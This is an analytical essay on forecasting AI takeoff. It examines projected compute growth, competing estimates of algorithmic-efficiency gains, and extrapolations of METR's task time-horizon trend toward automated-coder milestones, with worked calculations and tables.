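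A modeler can combine these limits into a growth rate for training compute that falls in steps: 5x a year now, 3.6x once runs stop getting longer, 2.5x once the leading labs' share of world compute peaks, and eventually about 1.5x if investment stops growing. The rates are fairly well grounded, but the dates of the changes are guesses. Labs could delay the slowdown by moving compute from experiments to final runs. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, so this shift could increase training compute by up to a factor of ten, but it could happen only once and would slow software progress.

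The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model accounted for limits on chip production, investment, hiring and energy. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year to its forecast. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, wrote that nobody had updated these projections since December and that he now expected more investment in AI than he had then. This implies that the compute projections were too low and the forecast dates somewhat too late.

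### If growth halves after 2028

Suppose that training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, starting in January 2027. Effective compute then grows 15x a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, until January 2029, when the growth rate of training compute halves. This means the rate in orders of magnitude falls from 0.70 to 0.35 a year, so training compute grows 2.2x a year. Halving the multiple instead would give 2.5x, which is close here, but the same method would turn growth of 1.5x into a decline.

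| Gap to the milestone | Constant growth | Compute growth halves | Compute and software growth both halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | September 2028 | September 2028 | September 2028 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | May 2030 | December 2030 | October 2031 |
| 6 orders of magnitude | February 2032 | May 2033 | March 2035 |

If the gap is four orders of magnitude, growth in the first two years covers 2.35 of them. The remaining 1.65 would take 1.4 years at the earlier rate and 2.0 years at the slower rate of 0.83 orders of magnitude a year, a delay of about seven months.

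The last column assumes that slower growth in experiment compute also halves software progress, which lengthens the delay for the same gap to 17 months. A model that slows training compute but keeps algorithmic efficiency on its old trend assumes that research hardly depends on experiments, or that AI labor makes up the difference.

A slowdown in the growth of computing power after 2028 doesn't affect a milestone that arrives before 2029. For forecasters who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues did in November 2026, it changes only the later part of the distribution. It matters much more to forecasters whose median is in the 2030s.

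## Measuring gains in algorithmic efficiency

The worked example above assumed that algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, a common choice. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year, and a few recent results fall below 3x. Some of that spread is noise, but researchers also use "algorithmic efficiency" for several quantities. They may mean how little training compute a developer needs to match an old model, how much the best models improve for a given amount of training compute, or how fast the price of running a model falls. The takeoff models of Davidson and the AI Futures Project predict frontier capability, so the relevant rate is the one for the best AI models.

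### Converting halving times

Many papers report a halving time for the compute requirement. With T in months, the yearly multiple is 2^(12/T).

| Halving time | Yearly multiple | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7x | 0.23 |
| 8 months | 2.8x | 0.45 |
| 3.6 months | 10x | 1.00 |
| 2 months | 64x | 1.81 |

The 16-month figure is the image-classifier result that Cotra started from. Economists often give natural-log growth rates instead, where 0.92 a year means growth of e^0.92, or 2.5x a year, not 1.92x. Rounding also matters over long periods. A halving time of 8.4 months is 2.7x a year, or about 20,000x in a decade, but rounding that to 3x a year gives 59,000x.

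### Efficiency as a remainder

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they measure how much capability has grown, subtract the part that extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to efficiency.

The usual estimate of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured capability by loss, the error a model makes when predicting text. They then fitted a regression that predicts loss from a model's size, the amount of text it trained on and the year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 1.8x to 6.3x a year.

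Compute and algorithms improved together over those years, so the regression has trouble separating their effects. It also assumes that all labs have equally good software at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho calls that assumption clearly false and cites a critique that could cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. With updated data, the interval widens to 1.5x to 64x. The estimate also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

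Takeoff milestones depend on what AI can do, and benchmarks measure that more directly than loss. The trouble is that a benchmark becomes useless within a few years, once models answer nearly everything. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by putting models and benchmarks on a single scale:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fit estimates all the values at once from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and excludes models with three or fewer results. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both. Scores depend only on the difference between C and D, scaled by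 α, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary and are set using one benchmark, WinoGrande.

Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, the ECI, uses the same method with different units. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led 167 to 164. That ranking might matter more than the overall one to someone modeling the automation of AI research.

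Ho and colleagues convert capability gains into efficiency gains by assuming that C = k ln F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training recipe but differ in size, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

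The weak point is k, which the paper estimates from only 12 models. Using the first two Llama families separately gives efficiency gains of 5x and 4x a year, but using Llama 3.1 gives 20x. The paper treats the Llama 3.1 result with suspicion but keeps it for lack of a strong reason to exclude it. Its overall range is 1x to 50x a year.

The efficiency estimate depends just as much on the figure used for compute growth. Frontier capability rose 0.55 units a year. With k at 0.168, this requires effective compute to grow e^(0.55/0.168), or 26 times, a year. If training compute grew 5x a year, efficiency must have grown about 5x. If training compute grew only 1.6x, the upper limit for most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, efficiency must have grown 16x.

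### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The 60× figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. Scher set a series of thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope shows how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

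The slopes ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. Scher's weighted average was 57x, which he rounded to 60x, but the median was only 16x. The 30,000x slope comes from the 45-point threshold, which xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. The slope is so steep because Grok 3 used a lot of compute for its level of capability, not because algorithms improved that much in a week. Without that threshold, the weighted average falls to about 25x. Scher's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

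Even a precise catch-up rate would be the wrong input for modeling frontier capability. A developer who is catching up knows the target is reachable, can copy published methods and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, while a developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) shows how much the definition matters within one dataset. It uses training compute, release period and developer to explain how 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed to reach a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5x a year. But the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a low fixed score needed 50 times less compute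 than the first model to reach it, and including small developers raises this to about 8,000 times.

They also attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute, which is probably too high. Their frontier begins with Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. It ends with GPT-4.5, which they say used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2. Llama 2 took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have taken 4 × 10²⁷, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

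The catch-up rate is still useful in takeoff models that include several competing labs or that estimate how soon a small group could copy an Automated Coder.

### Training and inference

The efficiency of inference, or running a trained model, can improve at a different rate from that of training. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used, because a reasoning model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them. Their largest sample had 138 prices from 93 models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

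"The Price of Progress" regresses the logarithm of price on benchmark score and date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price of a given score fell 5x to 10x a year, partly because of competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, the paper uses only open-weight models. Any company can host these, so their prices should stay close to costs. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices then gives an estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 3x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. Prices fell much faster at higher levels of capability. In the full sample, they fell 31x a year for the highest GPQA scores and 1.7x for the lowest.

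Training efficiency helps determine how capable the next model is. Inference efficiency determines how many copies of it a lab can run on its chips, and so how much research labor the AI supplies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore argues that inference efficiency is the right input for his own model, in which computing power and human staff stay fixed. He asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating under those conditions. Because the price study covers a short period and few models, he pools it with three estimates from training:

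| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Inference prices | 3.2x |
| Language-model loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7x |
| Image classification | 2.5x |
| Language-model improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.1x |
| Pooled value | 2.5x, range 1.5x to 7.5x |

The pooled value is a compromise, since three of the four inputs measure something other than what the model needs. The rate of efficiency growth also affects the model's outcome more than any other input. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

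### Gains that grow with scale

Effective compute does not account for the possibility that an improvement helps more in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing improvements from a small language model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half, and their combined gain was far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 regression implies for 2012 to 2023.

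They then trained models of different sizes using the Transformer, the architecture all leading language models now use, and the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they account for a total gain of 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The switch to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, make up 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930x and 2.2x a year, and some later work still uses those numbers.

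If gains depend on scale, measured efficiency can rise without new ideas. The researchers calculate that with compute growing 4.1x a year, the advantage of a modern Transformer over an LSTM grows 63% a year even if nobody changes the Transformer. Measured against a slightly older Transformer, the same models have a constant 2-fold advantage, so their measured efficiency doesn't grow. The 63% rate also depends on how fast compute grows. Assuming the advantage follows a power law, it would grow only about 15% a year if compute grew 1.5x a year.

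*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if a lab has enough training compute to exploit them. During a takeoff, automated researchers could then discover excellent algorithms and still have to wait for chips.

The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive but limited. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* considered the same possibility and left it out because the fitted effect was negligible. Controlled experiments are better evidence than a regression on historical models, but only at the scales tested. Scale also doesn't explain the most recent progress very well because, as Epoch AI points out, capabilities improved a lot in 2025 without much growth in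 training compute.

### Better data and distillation

If algorithmic efficiency improved 10x a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The two architectures are too similar for that to be plausible. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes most of what is counted as algorithmic progress to better training data.

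Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Newer data alone cut the compute requirement 12-fold, and newer recipes alone cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both cut it 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among architectural changes, which together gave a 7.9-fold gain, although their separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold. Multiplying individual improvements will therefore probably overstate the total efficiency gain, in these two cases by a factor of about three.

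The 1.57x figure is likely too low for frontier models. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, scored models on fairly easy questions, and left out synthetic data and everything after pretraining. Careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

Whether a gain comes from code or from data does not affect the calculation of effective compute, but it may matter a lot for predicting what happens when AI does the research. Gains from filtering existing text are limited because the amount of text on the internet is finite. However, automated researchers could run the necessary tests very quickly.

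Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Counting this as algorithmic progress would give a gain of more than 30-fold, but would leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability but doesn't necessarily make a higher one reachable, so a modeler should exclude distilled models when estimating frontier progress. This is difficult because developers often don't disclose which of their models are distilled.

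### Why agreement around 3x proves little

Three well-known estimates imply similar halving times: about 8 months for training from Epoch AI, 6 months from the 4x a year guessed by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 7.6 months from the price study's 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this similarity is a coincidence, because Epoch AI's figure mostly reflects the growing advantage of Transformers at scale, while the fall in inference prices mostly reflects distillation.

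Amodei's figure may include gains in hardware utilization that are already counted as growth in compute. Suppose a lab runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed, then buys many more and falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring utilization back to 60%, they make training 1.5 times as efficient, but a compute series that assumes constant utilization already includes that improvement. It is a guess that Amodei's figure includes such gains, but any figure that does would count them twice when combined with that compute series.

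The same post estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, add up to less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. It checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 at about 1/600 of the cost, seven years later. One plausible split of that gain is 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimizing code for particular chips and 8x from better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9x a year.

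Other apparent confirmations repeat the same estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study, and the range matches the interval from the 2024 regression. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5x for hardware, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithms to get roughly 10x a year for effective compute. It also cites the newer 6x estimate for algorithms, which would raise the product to about 22x. The newer estimates also share sources. Ho led both the 2024 regression and the Rosetta Stone paper, and Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates.

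### Choosing a value for a takeoff model

A modeler can get from this evidence to a usable number in five steps.

1. Decide what "the same result" means in the model. If capability is loss, use an estimate based on loss. If it is the ECI, use one based on the ECI.
2. Use models at the frontier and exclude distilled ones. Keep catch-up rates for competitors and inference rates for the number of AI workers.
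3. Take the growth of compute and of capability from the same models over the same years, and calculate efficiency as the remainder.
4. Check that hardware utilization, data and later training stages each count exactly once.
5. If the model includes a slowdown in compute, make part of the efficiency gain slow down with it.

For a model that uses the ECI, a reasonable central value is 6x a year, with a range of about 2x to 20x. The central value is the Rosetta Stone estimate and is close to the 6.3x that Lifland chose in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. The top of the range is the Llama 3.1 result, and the bottom allows for scale dependence. Epoch AI's overview gives a higher best guess of 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, because Ho tries to include post-training. For a model based on pretraining loss alone, 3x is still defensible.

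The table uses the distance formula to calculate the years to a milestone if training compute grows 5x a year. It includes the result of using the catch-up rate by mistake, to show how much the choice of rate matters.

| Gap in effective compute | Efficiency 3x | Efficiency 10x | Efficiency 60x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 3.4 years | 2.4 years | 1.6 years |
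| 6 orders of magnitude | 5.1 years | 3.5 years | 2.4 years |

Raising the estimated efficiency gain from 3x to 10x a year brings a milestone four orders of magnitude of effective compute away about a year closer, but only if the gap is fixed in effective compute, as in Davidson's model. When a modeler sets the gap by extending a capability trend, a higher efficiency rate also makes the gap larger. Suppose a milestone is 30 ECI points away and the frontier rises 15 points a year. The milestone is two years away at either rate, because the gap is 2.4 orders of magnitude at 3x and 3.4 at 10x. So a simulation that draws the gap and the efficiency rate independently will produce too wide a spread of dates.

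The rate of algorithmic progress still affects how such a model responds to change. If training compute grows by half as many orders of magnitude each year, the milestone moves from 2 years away to 2.8 at an efficiency gain of 3x per year, but only to 2.5 at 10x. If AI instead doubles the pace of software progress, the wait falls to 1.4 years at 3x and 1.3 at 10x.

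## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI agents can finish

The AI Futures Project originally anchored its forecast of the Automated Coder to METR's time horizon. Such a forecast depends on how fast the horizon is growing and how long it must become before a lab could do without human programmers. METR measures the growth, but the required length is a guess, as is the assumption that the growth will continue at the same rate.

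### From task results to a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish each task as quickly as they can. About four people typically attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent (a language model that can use tools and take many steps) then tries each task six times. An automatic scorer marks each try as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.

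METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains why task length is a useful measure. Agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge that any single step requires, and human time turned out to predict their success well. METR therefore fits a logistic curve for each agent:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so the left side is ln 4, or 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

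OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks, according to METR results quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The two horizons are 2.5 doublings apart, so β is about 0.57, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 43%. GPT-5 should therefore succeed about 36% of the time on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon.

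METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings of time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems in a row count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelancer, and an employee who already knew the code would often need less.

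### The measured doubling time

In its 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table compares the doubling times, with confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
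|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both columns cover mostly the same models, so newer AI systems do not explain the drop from 165 days to 131. The revised tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which makes the trend line steeper. Over ten doublings, the 34-day difference adds up to almost a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier and gave the switch to Time Horizon 1.1 as one of the reasons.

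The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
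| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its fitting, so its current figures for the earlier models may differ slightly from these.

The ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 are 3.6 doublings apart, or 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. The interval is wide because the suite had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Cotra counts 14 that Opus 4.6 solved at least sometimes and four that it solved reliably. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

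METR needed harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports its new results on a suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to press coverage summarized in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That rate roughly fits the earlier data. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 hours by September takes 1.7 doublings, or about four months each, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

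*WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a similar growth rate on a separate benchmark, with the horizon doubling every 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8 months). But its horizons are much longer than METR's, at 24 minutes for GPT-4 and 38 hours for Opus 4.6. A modeler can therefore use the growth rate from one benchmark to check the rate from another, but should not compare a threshold set on METR's scale with horizons from a different benchmark.

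### Work that a computer can't score

The tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have clear goals and automatic scoring. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and agents did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

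Earlier evidence suggested the same. METR had found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Labs can use such checks to train models, but this is harder when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

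In a takeoff model, extrapolating the software trend is less reliable for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) than for the Automated Coder. Programmers can test much of their work automatically. A SAR must also have research taste, and designing a useful evaluation is a fairly direct test of that. Extending the trend to a SAR therefore assumes that judgment improves as fast as coding, and METR's chart provides no evidence that it does.

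Even in computer work, the time a person needs for a task can be a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary software through its visual interface. Of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 44% of the tasks that take less than 30 minutes. The tasks required reading screens and clicking in the right places, which is easy for people and takes up little of their time.

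### Choosing the horizon that counts as AC

In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary for AC from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Most programming tasks take hours or days, but the threshold is longer because it has to account for all the differences between METR's tasks and a lab's real work, such as unclear goals, large existing codebases and coordination with other people. It also has to cover the hardest work that any of the lab's programmers do, since AC means the lab can do without all of them.

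Nobody can measure the threshold before AC arrives, but data from inside the labs suggest the size of the gap between tests and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on research tasks at OpenAI and Google with METR horizons extrapolated from models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months.

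That delay holds only if the two horizons grow at the same rate, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026. If he is right, the gap is widening and a fixed correction is too small. However, the METR values in his comparison are extrapolated, not measured in tests, and part of the factor of 33 may come from an error in converting ECI scores.

In February 2026 the longest 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 120,000 minutes. The number of doublings needed is

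log₂(120,000 ÷ 70) = 10.7

If each doubling takes four months, agents reach the threshold after 43 months, in September 2029. If each takes seven months, they reach it after 75 months, in May 2032. At the most recent rate of 3.6 months, they reach it in April 2029. A three-year threshold adds log₂ 3, or 1.6, doublings, which take six months at the four-month rate and 11 months at the seven-month rate.

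The forecast date depends more on whether the required success rate is 50% or 80% than on whether the task length is one working year or three. Opus 4.6 achieved 12 hours at 50% success. A working year is 7.4 doublings longer, which would be reached in July 2028 if each doubling takes four months. Applying a threshold meant for 80% success to a 50% horizon is an easy mistake that brings the date forward by more than a year.

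In the same update, Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Over 10.7 doublings, Kokotajlo's change brings AC forward by 16 months, nearly three times as much as his lower threshold does at the new doubling time.

### Whether later doublings get easier

All these dates assume that each doubling takes as long as the one before. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for departures from this, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". A simplified version shows its effect. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the previous one, n doublings take

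T × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d) months

If d is 1, growth is exponential and the total time is T × n. If d is below 1, growth is faster than exponential and the total time stays below T ÷ (1 − d). The table starts from a horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026. With a first doubling of four months and d = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite 40 months later, in June 2029.

| 80% horizon required | Doublings | Each takes 4 months | Each 10% quicker than the last | Each 10% slower than the last |
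|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.2 | June 2028 | November 2027 | May 2029 |
| 1 year | 10.7 | September 2029 | May 2028 | January 2032 |
| 3 years | 12.3 | March 2030 | July 2028 | July 2033 |
| 100 years | 17.4 | November 2031 | November 2028 | March 2040 |

If each doubling in task length is quicker than the last, the threshold hardly matters, because going from one month to 100 years takes only a year. If each doubling is slower than the last, it takes almost 11 years. When he built METR's simpler timelines model, Thomas Kwa pointed out that the parameter for this change in doubling time can by itself move AC in the AI Futures Model from 2028 to 2049.

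The main argument for faster growth is that extra length eventually stops making tasks harder. Someone who can run a one-year software project can probably run a two-year one, because the skills of planning, noticing mistakes and changing course are much the same. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require more new skills than going from one-year projects to two-year projects. Once an AI has all the skills that long projects require, it should be able to do projects of any length that people can, and its horizon would have no upper limit.

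Recent data give this some support. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But a trend that speeds up once and then stays at the new rate would produce a similar sequence. METR measured 89 days for models since 2024, and if growth were still accelerating, the doubling time should have kept falling after that. Instead, the November 2026 figure was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The tasks had changed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign of further acceleration.

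METR compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, which grows faster than exponentially, using models released from 2019 to March 2025. The exponential curve fit much better. This is decent evidence about those years, but the data end before most of the recent speed-up.

A commenter in tdo's thread read the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027* as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The best model in February 2026 reached 70 minutes, almost two doublings short. This rules out the curve as the commenter read it, but a less steep faster-than-exponential curve could still fit.

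*METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the faster growth since 2024 to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. Ten-fold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, which is the rate reported in November 2026, so growth had not slowed by then.

Agents' success rates fall more gradually with task length than they would if the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of a task. With constant risk, an agent's 50% horizon would always be 3.1 times its 80% horizon (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8). The actual ratio was 5.5 for GPT-5, and the best 50% horizon in February 2026 was about 10 times the best 80% horizon.

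Some analysts have concluded that an agent's risk of failure per minute declines as a task goes on. They fit the curve S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, s sets the time scale, and a κ below 1 means that the risk declines. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites estimates of κ of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. Under this curve, halving the risk at every moment multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/κ), which is 2 if κ is 1, 3.2 if it is 0.6 and 6.5 if it is 0.37. If agents' κ fell toward the human value, each halving of the risk would therefore lengthen the horizon by a larger factor.

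*Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows why time-horizon data can't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls over the course of a task. If risk is constant within every task but some tasks are far riskier per minute than others, the agent fails the risky tasks quickly, and the long tasks it completes are mostly low-risk. Risk then appears to fall over time when the tasks are combined. Only repeated attempts at the same task can show whether risk falls within tasks or just differs between them.

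*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) supports this objection with data from METR's repeated runs. In 83% of cases, an AI's attempts at a given task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with only about 60% expected from the fitted curves if each attempt is independent. Success evidently depends a lot on features of the task other than its length, so a flatter curve is weak evidence that long tasks will get easier.

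### Errors in the human times

Every horizon estimate depends on how long people take to do the tasks, and METR has few measurements for the longest ones. It timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, treating the time people take on each task as uncertain. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

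A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts a forecast by about five months at the four-month rate. If the same error affects the whole chart, it moves every point up or down by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, a possibility that ErnestScribbler mentions but the public data can't test. Those people would finish faster than an average professional, so the growth in horizons would look slower than it was.

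Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, which would remain even if every human time were measured exactly. METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They dropped that assumption and estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AIs. Then they fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. On all 12 of their measures, their model predicted success on tasks not used to fit it better than a version of METR's method did.

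Difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes humans over most of the range, but it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. The best models' horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the growth in that period took less improvement than one would infer from the chart.

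The effect on the overall trend is small. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, their estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. For the strongest AIs, the different methods give nearly the same answer, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

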